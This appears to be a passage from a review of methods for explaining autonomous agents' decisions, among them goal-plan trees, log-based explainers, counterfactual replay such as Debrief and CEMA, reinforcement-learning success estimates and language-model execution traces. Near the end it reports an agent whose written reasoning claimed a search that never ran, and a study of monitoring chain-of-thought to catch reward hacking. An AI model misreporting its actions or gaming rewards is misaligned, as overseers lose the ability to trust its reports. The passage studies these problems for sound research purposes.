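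The filter removes far fewer factors when the foil is further away in the tree. Suppose the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" The two actions branch apart at the top of the tree, so all six factors remain under Winikoff's definition. The answer would include Ann's absence and the agent's preference for its own card over a colleague's, although neither is relevant to the shop. For *sone* goals, Winikoff has an extra filter that removes options listed before the foil. If the agent had to try the office, then the shop, then the kitchen, the answer to a question about the shop would no longer mention Ann. The definition has no such filter for *one* goals, though adding it would probably help.

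### When the questioner names no foil

People often ask "Why did you do X?" with an alternative in mind that they don't mention. Winikoff's method then works out the answer for every valid foil and combines them:

*E*(*X*/?) = the union of *E*(*X*/*f*) over all *f* in *vf*(*X*)

Here *E*(*X*/*f*) is the set of factors for "Why X instead of f?", and *vf*(*X*) is the set of valid foils. The method therefore drops a factor only if it would drop that factor for every foil.

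Intuitively, a valid foil is something the agent did not do but could have done instead of X. Checking this directly requires exploring all the agent's possible runs, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. X and the foil must lie under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option. Getting the card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to the office and going to the shop. Going to the shop brings in all six factors by itself, so leaving the foil unstated gives the full answer again. In this example, the questioner has to name the foil to get a shorter answer.

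Going to the kitchen has no valid foil, because by then the agent has already committed to getting coffee from the kitchen. Read literally, the formula would combine no answers and return an empty explanation. A builder would need to have the agent give the full answer instead, or direct the questioner to the earlier choice.

### How much shorter the answers are

A contrastive answer can never be longer than the full one, because the filter only removes factors. To measure how much it removes, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, a maximum depth of five and no more than five children per goal. The settings are based on a 22-node tree from an earlier pancake-making agent. For every action in every tree, the software produced a run that included the action, then compared the lengths of the full and contrastive answers for each valid foil.

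The longer the full answer, the more the contrastive answer shortened it. When the full answer had more than ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same length. Deeper trees have more choices above an action, and the filter presumably discards most of what those choices add. Winikoff also found that contrastive answers were substantially shorter for two trees that other people had written for a planning competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics task.

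The test counts every valid foil equally, but people probably ask about some alternatives far more than others. The typical saving would be larger than measured if they mostly ask about close alternatives, as with the two cards, and smaller if they mostly ask about distant ones. The test also measures only the length of answers, and a separate study of whether people prefer the shorter ones had mixed results.

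### Fixed patterns

An earlier method selects reasons by their position in the tree. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, built trees for virtual characters in training software, such as firefighters whose behaviour a trainee has to understand. They compared five patterns for explaining an action:

- G+1, the goal directly above it;
- G+2, the goal two levels above it;
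- B+1, the belief that allows the agent to adopt it;
- B+2, the belief one level higher;
- Gnext, the goal or action that follows it.

In three small studies, people judged which explanations were most useful. Eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy first explained the characters' actions in their own words. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained a single belief, goal or similar element and the other 26 contained two. This supports short answers, although the instructors were explaining individual actions to trainees. A supervisor trying to reconstruct a whole mission may want more.

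The best pattern depended on the type of action and the listener. Twenty people who did not know the job chose between explanations of a leading firefighter's actions. They picked B+1 in 85 per cent of cases where the character had chosen one of several options. For steps in a fixed sequence, they picked G+1 in 43 per cent of cases and B+1 in 34 per cent. The navy instructors favoured goals more strongly for such steps, picking G+1 in 51 per cent of cases and B+1 in 28 per cent. Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers get more from hearing beliefs because beliefs are harder to guess than goals.

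In the third study, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues used the pancake agent and asked 30 people to rate explanations from three of the patterns. They concluded that the explanation of every action seemed to need at least one element besides the action's parent goal. The best combination of pattern and action type scored only 3.4 out of 5 for usefulness.

Based on these results, Harbers and colleagues recommend B+1 and G+1 together as the default. They make an exception for an action that is one of several options, because its parent goal may nearly repeat it, as in "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop". In that case they replace G+1 with G+2, which gives a reason such as buying ingredients. Winikoff's rule of leaving out choices has the same effect.

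For the coffee agent, this guideline would give "I had my own card and wanted kitchen coffee". Like Winikoff's contrastive answer, this explanation has two factors, but the two answers share only the belief about the card. The fixed pattern gives the purpose of the action and leaves out the alternative. It would suit someone who doesn't know why the agent needed a card, but not someone who wonders why it didn't borrow one.

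None of the five patterns includes a valuing. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, and that single-factor explanations were too short. A fixed pattern is still easier to build, since the software only has to look one or two levels up and does not need information about which other options were open at the time.

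### The "why" button

The rules so far start from a tree and use the execution trace to fill in the details. Software can also start from a log and work backwards. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (2019), Koeman, Dennis and colleagues did this for agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language, by adapting a debugging tool that records changes to an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions instead of full snapshots.

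Each kind of event has its own rule for finding the event that explains it:

- The agent performed an action because it had selected a plan containing that action.
- It selected the plan because its beliefs met the plan's condition and the triggering event had occurred.
- It had a goal because an earlier plan included that goal, or because the programmer gave the agent the goal at the start.
- It held a belief because it perceived something, because a plan added the belief, or because the programmer supplied it.

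Software could apply these rules repeatedly until it reached the start of the program, but that would give most users far too much detail. By default, the explanation stops at the reason for selecting a plan or starting an intention, and the user can click on part of the answer to continue from there. A robot may also alternate between several intentions, carrying out a few steps of each at a time. The log numbers each intention so that the software doesn't explain a step in one intention by a plan that belongs to another.

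For the coffee agent, the button would produce something like "I selected a plan containing this action because I had my own card and had the goal of getting a staff card". Clicking the goal would lead to the plan for kitchen coffee. The answer explains what led to the action but does not mention the colleague's card. Koeman and colleagues left "why not" questions for later work.

The log contains logical expressions that most users could not read, so a developer writes a dictionary for each application to translate them. In one prototype, an uncrewed aircraft chooses a path between the legs of an oil rig according to the wind and how much risk is acceptable. Its dictionary turns `enactRoute(route2, t2)` into "enact route2 with target t2", which is hardly plain English but is readable for someone who knows the routes. The aircraft software's developers confirmed that the explanations would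 be useful to its expected users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting rigs, but Koeman and colleagues had not yet tried the explanations on those users. If a dictionary entry mistranslates an expression, every answer that uses the entry will be wrong, even though the log is correct.

### Finding the moment an alternative became impossible

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, add the missing contrast to a log-based method. Their example is a household robot, written in the BDI language AgentSpeak, that orders five beers online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. To explain why, the software:

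1. finds the plan that led the robot to order beer;
2. searches the plan library for a plan that would have fetched one, choosing the most similar if there are several;
3. lists the conditions that the second plan has and the first does not;
4. searches the log backwards for the last event that made each of those conditions false.

The plan for fetching a beer requires a beer to be in the fridge, and the log shows that the robot removed its belief that there was one just before it placed the order. Winikoff's method would also report that there was no beer in the fridge. Davies and Esfandiari's method also reports when the robot found this out, which would help an investigator who suspects a faulty sensor.

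In another of their three examples, a self-driving car turns left instead of right. The condition that separates the two plans is whether the car's chosen route goes right. Citing only that condition would give a nearly circular explanation: the car turned left because it was no longer going to turn right. The useful information is earlier in the log, where a report of heavy traffic led the car to change its route.

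The method has trouble explaining why an agent did not choose an alternative that was possible. If someone asked the coffee agent why it did not borrow a colleague's card, the method would search for an event that made borrowing impossible and find none, because a colleague's card was available. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that the software can explain a choice between two workable plans only if the log includes the reason for selecting one.

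### A separate explainer

Robots in dangerous places need to give answers that operators and regulators can rely on. In Luckcuck and colleagues' design for hazardous environments, the central component receives all of the robot's information and contains a BDI agent, which makes the high-level decisions, and an explainer, which answers questions about them. The design restricts machine learning to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images.

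The explainer stores the sensor data and beliefs, which plan they triggered, and why. To explain past actions, it can use a log in the same way as the "why" button. It can also adapt its answers to the questioner's job, or shorten them in an emergency so the operator has time to act.

The design also covers questions about what the robot cannot do. In one example, a nuclear inspector asks the rover in a waste store, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The explainer passes the agent the instruction to go there as a dry run. The agent evaluates its plan, finds that it cannot carry it out, and returns the obstacle. The explainer can then answer that, according to the map, the waypoint is closer to a storage drum than the rover is allowed to go. Luckcuck and colleagues expect that most agents' reasoning cycles would need changes before an explainer could trigger them this way.

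A dry run has an advantage over a separately drawn tree because its answer comes from the same code that makes the decisions. However, a dry run tests only one instruction under the agent's current beliefs. If the map shows a drum in the wrong place, the rover might reject a safe waypoint and accept a dangerous one. For broader assurance, Luckcuck and colleagues point to a program that can exhaustively check whether a Gwendolen agent's decisions satisfy a given rule, though it cannot check whether the map is accurate.

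Keeping the explainer separate from the agent can also mean storing the same knowledge twice. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page on the GOAL agent language's website, raises this problem with the separate explanation agent that Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2006. If a developer changes the agent's plans but forgets to update the explainer's copy, the explainer will describe plans the agent no longer follows. Luckcuck and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the agent and the explainer access to the same plans.

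### When the tree is wrong

The plans of a BDI program contain much of what a goal-plan tree needs, but designers still decide how to divide the goals, what to name them and what type to give each one. The agent's behaviour does not determine these choices. Harbers and colleagues give the example of a firefighter who has to go to the head officer and report new information. A designer could treat these as two goals in sequence, or make going to the officer part of reporting. The firefighter would do the same things either way, but G+1 would give different reasons for them, so a log of the firefighter's actions would not show which explanation was right.

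Harbers and colleagues also suggest adding background beliefs that are always true, so that the agent can mention them. Such a belief could have supplied the reason missing from MYCIN's tetracycline rule. But a condition that is always true cannot affect what the agent does. It may explain why the designer wrote the rule, but presenting it as something the agent took into account would be misleading.

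The valuings are the least reliable part of the extraction rules. Suppose the coffee agent goes to the kitchen when it has enough money to buy coffee at the shop. Under the rule, this means that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If it had gone to the shop, the rule would have given the opposite preference. An inferred valuing therefore sounds like a reason but only restates that the agent chose one available option over another.

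An agent's stated preference can also be false. By default, a Gwendolen agent with several workable plans selects the one listed first in the program. Suppose a programmer happened to list the kitchen before the shop. If the designer of the tree marks the choice as *one*, the agent will say that it preferred kitchen coffee, when it only took the first available option. The correct type is *sone*, which produces no valuing. MYCIN's order of diagnoses similarly came from the numbering of its rules, but MYCIN did not present that numbering as a medical judgement.

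A designer can avoid this by recording the preferences the agent uses. In Winikoff and colleagues' version of the coffee example, each option has values for quality, cost and distance, and the user, Jo, cares most about quality. The software can then explain that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most. It can also explain an exception, such as choosing the kitchen because it was cheaper and closer. Jo's preferences rank the shop above the kitchen, so the valuing in the 2026 example would be wrong for Jo. The two papers may assume different preferences, but readers can't check this because the 2026 tree doesn't include the values.

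An agent's recorded values are reliable reasons for its actions only if it uses them to select plans. *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, describes BDI agents that select plans this way. If only the explainer uses the values, while the agent takes the first plan in its list, the explanations will be more detailed but no more faithful.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to miss because a wrong reason reads as smoothly as a right one. One explanation that Winikoff generated for the study with people comes from a search-and-rescue drone that has just handed supplies to a first responder. One of its reasons is "I have a task to guide the first responder", although its task was to deliver supplies. The error could be in the tree or in the English wording, which Winikoff wrote by hand from the software's output. The other reasons fit the situation, so a hurried reader might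 well accept this one too.

An assessor can catch some errors by comparing the tree with the decision records. If a record lists an option that the tree lacks, or shows the agent taking a branch whose condition was false, the tree does not match the program. This check would miss a false preference, because any choice between open options is consistent with some preference. To test for one, the assessor could reorder the plans in the program and run the same situation again. If the agent now goes to the shop instead of the kitchen, its original choice came from the order of the plans rather than a preference for the kitchen.

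## Finding reasons the agent did not record

Researchers can experiment on an agent by reordering its plans and rerunning a situation, whether or not the software saved a reason at the time. They have also counted the outcomes of an agent's past actions and fitted simpler models to its behaviour. These methods require less work from a designer than decision records or goal-plan trees do, and some work on learned policies, which usually have neither.

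### Debrief and the origin of replay

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, which explains the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot built in the Soar architecture. Debrief replays a remembered decision with one feature of the situation changed to see what the decision depended on. In a typical mission, the pilot patrols in a loop and spots an unknown aircraft on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot destroys it with a missile and resumes the patrol. Afterwards, the user reads a summary of the mission, selects a statement and asks about it.

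Encoding the principles behind the rules, as Swartout had done for medical advice, was hard for an agent that had to perceive, plan, react and learn in real time. Debrief leaves the pilot's reasoning as it is and experiments on it after the mission:

1. Store: whenever the pilot takes a step that the developers have marked as explainable, Debrief saves the step and every attribute of the situation that has changed since the last saved step.
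2. Rebuild: when the user asks about a step, Debrief reassembles the situation from those changes.
3. Check: it runs the decision again in the rebuilt situation, cut off from the flight simulator, and confirms that the pilot selects the same action.
4. Remove: it deletes one attribute at a time and reruns the decision. If the pilot selects a different action, the attribute mattered.

The developers have to list the attributes that are relevant to explanations and how each can change, but not how the pilot uses them. The check in the third step guards against a timing error, because Debrief saves the situation just after the pilot selects an action, when the action may already have changed it. If the decision does not recur, Debrief goes back to the previous saved situation and looks for a mixture of the two that produces the decision.

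In Johnson's main example, the user asks about the statement "I started using my weapons", which refers to a decision called "employ weapons". Debrief needed seven simulations of altered situations to explain it. Two showed that the bogey mattered, and five showed which facts about it mattered. The rule that Soar learned from replaying the original situation lists what the decision required: the pilot had contact with the bogey, knew it was hostile, regarded it as the main threat, had chosen a path to intercept it, and had met the rules of engagement, which set out when the pilot may attack.

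Seven is a small number for a situation with many attributes, and it is small because Soar saves the result of each simulation as a new rule containing only the conditions that affected the result. If Debrief deletes an attribute that the rule does not mention, the rule still matches and supplies the answer without another simulation. As a result, nearly every simulation Debrief runs uncovers something significant. The saved rules also apply to similar decisions later, although Johnson left it to future experiments to measure how much time they save from one mission to the next.

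The reruns also show what the pilot would have done under slightly different circumstances. In this case it would have flown towards the bogey to close the distance, and Debrief included this in its answer. The user could then ask why the pilot believed it had met the rules of engagement. Debrief replied that the pilot knew the bogey was hostile, had identified it electronically and had received confirmation from the surveillance plane. To explain a belief, Debrief finds the step where the belief appeared. If necessary, it deletes the belief and reruns the step to see whether the belief comes back.

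Debrief had more than 1,700 rules and learned another 500 to 1,000 in a typical session. It had a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases and could describe or explain 66 types of event in fights against one or two opponents. Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and gaining confidence in it. They often wanted to ask about its beliefs, so Johnson added that type of question. Johnson considered the clumsy English the system's weakest point, but it did not bother the pilots much. Johnson does not give the number of pilots or compare Debrief's answers with an independent account of the agent's reasons, so their feedback is better evidence that the answers were useful than that they were correct.

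### What removing one feature at a time can miss

Suppose the robot on the bridge mission turns back if the road is flooded or its battery is below 30 per cent, and both conditions are true. The table shows what the robot does when a replay removes one or both of them.

| Road flooded | Battery low | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | turns back |
| no | yes | turns back |
| yes | no | turns back |
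| no | no | drives on |

Removing only the flood or only the low battery changes nothing, because the other is enough to turn the robot back. A method that removes one feature at a time, as Debrief does, would therefore treat both as irrelevant.

A partial explanation can be more misleading than an empty one, which at least shows the user that something is missing. Suppose the robot turns back only if it has also photographed the bridge. Removing that fact does change the decision, so the robot would explain, "I turned back because I had photographed the bridge." The statement is true and sounds complete, but it leaves out both obstacles.

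Testing every combination of features would solve the problem, but it soon takes too long. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs and 1,048,575 combinations in all. A faster method is to remove features one at a time, leaving each one out if its removal makes no difference. If the replay removes the flood first, the robot still turns back. If it then removes the low battery as well, the robot drives on, so the low battery alone was enough to turn it back. Removing the low battery first would identify the flood instead. A builder could run the test in several orders and have the robot report each set of reasons it finds.

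Johnson acknowledges that Debrief may also miss reasons that depend on something being absent. For example, a pilot might fire partly because no friendly aircraft are nearby. The remembered situation then contains no friendly aircraft for Debrief to delete, and Soar's learning cannot always trace a rule that tests for an absence. Soar developers work around this by entering missing information explicitly, with a value such as "unknown", which Debrief can then remove like any other. This works only for absences that a developer thought to represent.

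### Replaying a scene with other drivers in it

Debrief reruns one pilot's decision in a frozen situation. On a road, changing what one driver does also changes how the others respond, so a replay has to simulate what happens next. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that runs such simulations for self-driving cars.

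In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. To explain the lane change, CEMA goes back to a moment before it and simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued, drawn from a model that assigns probabilities to the other vehicles' destinations and paths. CEMA then compares the simulations in which the car changes lanes with those in which it doesn't.

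The comparison gives two kinds of reason. To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA calculates

effect on an outcome = average with the lane change − average without it

for outcomes such as journey time, braking and collisions. As an invented example, suppose the journey takes an average of 20 seconds in the simulations with a lane change and 26 seconds in the rest. The lane change then saves six seconds, and if this is the largest effect, CEMA reports it as the purpose. To find what in the traffic led to the lane change, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from the vehicles' behaviour, and ranks each feature by its weight in the model. In the actual scenario, CEMA answered that changing lanes would shorten the time to the goal. When asked why, it said that the other vehicle would be slower, and when asked about that, that the vehicle would decelerate and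 turn right.

Varying many features at once helps to reveal two causes when either alone would have produced the action. If CEMA simulated the bridge mission with a flood in half the runs and, independently, a low battery in half, the robot would turn back in every run with a flood but only half of those without one. The same would be true of the low battery, so both would appear as causes. However, if two features nearly always occur together in the simulations, as slowing down and turning right may, the model cannot reliably separate their effects. Changing one while holding the other fixed would be a better test.

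CEMA's answers agreed in all four scenarios with explanations from the experts who had designed the car's planner, which is a better check on correctness than Debrief had. CEMA still found the main causes after Gyevnar and colleagues added traffic to the first scenario until it contained 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant. In a separate study, 200 people rated its explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other participants. But the researchers translated each question into a formal query by hand, and CEMA needs a model that can simulate the traffic realistically.

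### Letting a language model choose the experiments

In a later system, AXIS, a language model decides which alternatives to simulate. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give it four commands:

- ADD puts another vehicle in the scene, with a starting point and a destination.
- REMOVE takes a vehicle out.
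- WHATIF makes a vehicle do something else from a given moment.
- WHAT returns a vehicle's state and action at a given moment.

The model reads the result of each simulation, drafts an explanation and chooses the next command, for up to ten rounds. With ADD, the model can test some of the absences that Debrief could miss. For example, to find out whether a car pulled out because the road was clear, it can add a vehicle and see whether the car waits.

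One model, DeepSeek-R1, was asked why a car had changed lanes. Its answer, based on two simulations, was that the car was avoiding another vehicle. When the other vehicle did not make its manoeuvre, the car stayed in its lane, and when that vehicle was missing, the car had nothing to avoid. A reader can check this evidence by rerunning the simulations, but a reason given without evidence can't be checked this way.

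Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios, comparing AXIS with the same models explaining the scene without a simulator. A separate model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 by comparing them with an expert's. Simulation raised the average score for all five models, from 2.64 to 3.18 for DeepSeek-V3, for example. It also helped the scoring model identify the car's goal for four of the five models, but its predictions of the car's next action improved for only two and worsened for three. The margins of error are wide. The comparison also favours AXIS, because the researchers used its best explanation from all the rounds, chosen partly by the same correctness score they then reported.

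A model can run good experiments and still give a poor explanation. After several rounds, Llama 3.3 tended to remove a vehicle it had not tested and then base its whole explanation on that last result, even if the vehicle was irrelevant to the question. A builder could reduce this risk by showing the user the simulations and their outcomes alongside the explanation.

*MACIE* (2025) describes a method for explaining groups of agents that estimates how much one agent contributed to what the group achieved. The method replaces everything the agent does with baseline actions, then uses a learned causal model to estimate how the other agents and the outcome would have changed. It repeats this with different baseline actions and averages the results. The result does not explain why the agent acted as it did, and any error in the learned model carries over into it.

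### Counting how often an action led to success

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning choose actions by their Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. "I went left because its Q-value was −0.181" may be a faithful answer, but it means nothing to most people. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, replace the Q-value with an estimate of how likely the action is to succeed. Their robot stores every situation and action it goes through in an episodic memory, and calculates

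probability of success = uses of the action in successful attempts ÷ all uses of the action

separately for each situation. They tested this on a simulated robot that has to get from room 0 to a table in room 5. Two equally long routes lead there, and each room on the way has an exit that ends the attempt in failure. In each room the robot can go through the left door, go through the right door or stay where it is.

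Suppose the robot has made five attempts, with these invented results:

| Attempt | Actions in room 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | reached the table |
| 2 | right | took an exit |
| 3 | left | took an exit |
| 4 | stay, then right | reached the table |
| 5 | right | reached the table |

The robot has gone right four times and succeeded three times, so its estimated success rate for going right is 75 per cent. It has gone left once and failed, and stayed once and succeeded, so the estimates for those actions are 0 and 100 per cent. Staying has the highest estimate, although it did not bring the robot closer to the table, because it is credited with the result of what the robot did next.

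After 50 attempts, the robot's estimated probability of success was 48.09 per cent for going left, 70.46 for going right and 64.24 for staying. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the robot could say it went right because that gave it the best chance. But the building is symmetrical, and the robot favoured the right-hand route only because it had explored it more. In a second version, where one move in ten could go astray, it happened to explore the left first and the estimates favoured left. After 300 attempts, all three estimates were similar in both versions, so the robot could no longer cite them as a reason for preferring one door.

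The count also includes every failure from when the robot was still learning. A robot that now reaches the table reliably will keep reporting too low a figure until its later successes outweigh its early failures. A count of only recent attempts would be more accurate, but based on less data.

### Doing without the full memory

Storing every step takes more space as the robot gains experience, and it does not suit robots that work from camera images, because these robots hardly ever see exactly the same situation twice. Cruz and colleagues therefore developed two alternatives.

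One learns the probabilities as the robot goes along. It keeps a second table next to the Q-values, with one estimate *P* for each situation and action. After each step it updates the estimate:

new *P* = old *P* + *α* × (*φ* + next *P* − old *P*)

Here *φ* is 1 if the step completes the task and 0 otherwise, "next *P*" is the estimate for the robot's next situation and action, and *α* is the learning rate, 0.3 in the experiment. If the old estimate is 0.5 and the next is 0.8, a step that does not complete the task raises the old estimate to 0.59. In the six-room building, the robot needs only 18 estimates, however many attempts it makes.

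The other alternative stores nothing extra and converts the Q-value directly:

*P* ≈ ½ × log₁₀(*Q* ÷ *R*) + 1

*R* is the reward for completing the task. The software keeps the result between 0 and 1, and lowers it if moves can go astray. With a reward of 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 89.7 per cent. In the six-room building, this method was closer to the counted figures than the second table was, with a typical error of 8 to 10 percentage points when moves never went astray. It is the only one of the three methods that the researchers applied to a robot arm sorting objects from camera images. There, it estimated that grabbing an object gave the arm a 59 per cent chance of sorting everything, compared with 38 per cent for moving left.

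It is doubtful whether this number is a probability. The formula assumes that the robot will get the reward and that the Q-value is lower than the reward only because the reward is some steps away. In the experiment, each step of delay reduced the value by a tenth, so 0.621 corresponds to about four and a half steps. A robot that never failed would still report less than 100 per cent from any room more than one step from the table. Cruz and colleagues chose the formula's shape to match the results of their other two methods, and its derivation does not include any measure of the risk of failure.

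A more basic problem is that neither the count nor the second table affects the robot's choices. Cruz and colleagues state that the Q-values drive the robot's behaviour and the *P* values serve only to explain it, so deleting the second table would not change what the robot does. When the robot says, "I went right because it had a 70 per cent chance of success," it gives a reason that played no part in the choice, even if the figure is correct. It could avoid the false claim by saying, "I went right, and that has led to the table in three of four attempts."

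*Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (2022) describes an agent whose explanations draw on memories it uses to act. During a task, the software records each memory weighted above 0.5 in guiding the agent, along with the action taken. The resulting list is harder to read than a percentage, but it includes memories that influenced the choice.

People prefer probabilities to Q-values. In a trial by Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), described in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, 183 people rated explanations of a robot's actions from 0 (useless) to 10 (extremely useful). Those who knew little about machine learning gave the probabilities an average of 7.56 and the Q-values 1.94, although the probabilities were the less faithful explanation because the robot had acted on the Q-values.

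### Fitting a simpler model and putting it into words

A neural network's policy may involve millions of numbers, but much of its behavior may follow a pattern that a short list of tests can describe. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) look for such a pattern in records of what the agent observed and did. They tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue team, in which an engineer clears rubble from rooms and a medic treats victims.

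The software first fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, to the recorded behaviour. To explain one action, it follows the tests that lead to that action, such as whether the next room is unexplored. It gives these tests, a description of the task and some examples to the language model GPT-4, which writes the explanation. In one case, the explanation was that the medic moved east to get closer to an unexplored room.

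The user can then ask why the medic ignored a victim in another room. GPT-4 replies that the tests do not mention the victim, which suggests that the medic either did not observe the victim or did not take the victim into account. This is a reasonable guess, but the tree may have reached the same action through a different test that correlates with a victim's presence. Zhang and colleagues say only that the tests show what the agent "may have reasoned with".

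In their study, 32 people preferred these explanations to fixed sentences made from the same tests, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to them. GPT-4 made fewer false statements when given the tests than when given examples of the agent's behaviour or only the task description. Five people tried asking follow-up questions, which they mostly found useful when the agent behaved oddly and unnecessary when it did what they expected.

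Later results show more clearly what the tree contributes. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) included agents that explored every room before clearing any rubble. They picked moments when such an agent takes the same step as one that clears rubble as soon as it can. Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed the agent was trying to rescue people quickly, and identified its strategy correctly in none of 20 explanations. With the tree, it identified the strategy correctly in 18 of 20, but the agent's immediate goal in only 7.

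The 2025 paper also reports a study in which 29 people tried to predict the agent's next move. They did better with the explanations than without them, and about as well as with explanations from a human expert, although this time they preferred the expert's. They could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. Some said that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or better, because it might have been true of another agent.

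Better predictions do not show that an explanation is faithful, since people can predict an action from a pattern unrelated to its cause. Changing the situation makes the test stricter. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this with question-answering models. A predictor guesses the model's answer to an altered question, first without the explanation of its original answer and then with it.

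### Agreement in actions and agreement in reasons

Before trusting a fitted model, researchers usually check how well it imitates the agent. *ReShap* (2026), which fits interpretable models to game-playing policies, defines the fidelity score as the percentage of situations in which the model's action matches the policy's.

A fitted tree can match every recorded action and still lead to the wrong explanation. If the victims lay under rubble in every recorded run of the rescue task, a tree that tests for rubble would match a medic's policy that responds to victims. GPT-4 would then explain that the medic went to a room because of the rubble. Putting a victim in a room without rubble would expose the mistake.

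A model fitted to an agent's behaviour is more reliable if its training data include situations that the agent would not normally meet. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) fit rules to policies that control continuous quantities, such as a car's acceleration. They group the situations the agent has visited, make small random changes to typical ones, and run the policy to see what it does in each. This adds situations close to those the agent usually meets, but leaves more unusual ones untested. They also measure separately how closely the rules imitate the policy, how well the rules perform the task and how large they are. A small set of rules that performs well can still be a poor guide to the policy, because it may succeed by different means.

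### Whether a reconstruction counts as an explanation

One can accept Langley's requirement of genuine insight into the decision without ruling out opaque learned policies. If changing one feature of a situation changes what the agent does, the decision depended on that feature, even if no one can read the agent's internal workings. Testing a reconstructed reason in this way can provide evidence for it beyond its plausibility.

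Debrief supports this reply. Soar deliberately prevents a program from inspecting its own rules, just as people cannot easily observe how their own memory works, so Debrief has to find out what mattered by changing the situation and observing the pilot's choice. The same procedure can be applied to a neural network. None of Langley's objections to Debrief concerns replay.

But Debrief had an advantage that many networks lack. Its pilot described the situation in terms such as "bogey" and "known hostile", which the software could delete and a person could understand. A network that steers by camera receives only pixels. Intervention can still test whether it turned round because of the flood, even if nobody can read its reasoning, but someone has to think of floods as a possible reason and edit the image to show a dry road.

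Zhang and colleagues defend reconstructions on different grounds. They concede that no such method can guarantee an accurate representation of the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be "faithful enough to be *useful*". People understand each other, their pets and even robots through rough mental models, which help them plan. This is a good argument for explanations that help a teammate anticipate a robot's next move. It is much weaker for accident investigations, where investigators often need to know why the agent departed from its usual pattern. A model of that pattern is most likely to be wrong in those cases.

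The case for tested reconstructions also depends on how well the test reproduces the original decision. If a replay with all features unchanged produces a different decision, any explanation drawn from the replay applies to that decision rather than the original.

The simulated world must also respond as the real one would. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) points out that a realistic simulator may not exist for an agent that acts in the real world, in which case an analyst must rely on knowledge of similar agents. In the paper's example, an agent picks up a green pill when the left door is open, and the analyst wants to know what it would have picked up if the right door had been open. The analyst can answer only by assuming that such agents come in two types, one that likes green pills and one that likes red, and the answer may be wrong if that assumption is false.

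Even a perfect replay cannot show whether an agent considered an alternative, which a supervisor may want to know. Suppose one robot compares the river road with the ridge track before choosing, while another has learned to take the river road whenever it is dry. If both respond in the same way to every change, replay cannot distinguish them. It can show that either robot would have taken the ridge track if the river road had been flooded, but not whether the robot considered that track at the time. A supervisor can find that out only from a record made during the decision or by inspecting the agent's internals.

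A fitted tree can still help an assessor decide what to replay. If the tree suggests that the medic moved east because the next room was unexplored, the assessor can mark that room as explored and run the medic's actual policy again. If the medic stays where it is, its decision depended on whether the room had been explored. If the medic still moves east, either the tree is wrong or the medic had another sufficient reason, and the assessor needs to change more than one feature to find out which.

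## Explaining language-model agents from their execution traces

A language-model agent works mostly in text, so people can read its execution trace more easily than that of a robot controlled by a neural network. For each step, the trace can include the context the model received, the reasoning it wrote before acting, the tool it called and the result. Suppose a user asks why an agent booked one hotel instead of the cheaper one next door. The trace might contain a search, a page of prices and the sentence "The cheaper hotel has no lift, so I'll take the other one." An explainer could repeat that sentence, but the trace does not establish that the missing lift was the reason for the choice.

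### Written reasoning as evidence

Langley and colleagues likened an agent's episodic memory to a think-aloud protocol. A language model's written reasoning is closer to such a protocol than anything a planner stores. The model writes it during the task, in ordinary language, and often includes options it rejected, which rarely appear in its tool calls. The text can also influence the outcome, because it is part of the model's input when the model chooses its next action.

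A planner's saved ratings are the numbers it used to choose, but a language model's reasoning is only its own report and may leave out what decided the choice. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) therefore call reasoning traces necessary but insufficient. They recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed, the tool's output and any change in the agent's state, and showing the user where these don't match.

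*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of annotated agent runs, including one in which the agent's reasoning did not match its actions. The agent wrote that it would now call its search agent with a detailed task, but the code it ran only printed the task. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the search had taken place.

Omissions are harder to spot, and they matter most when a model engages in reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task as intended. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a second model monitoring a coding agent could detect reward hacking far better when it read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. The monitor could be a weaker model than the agent.

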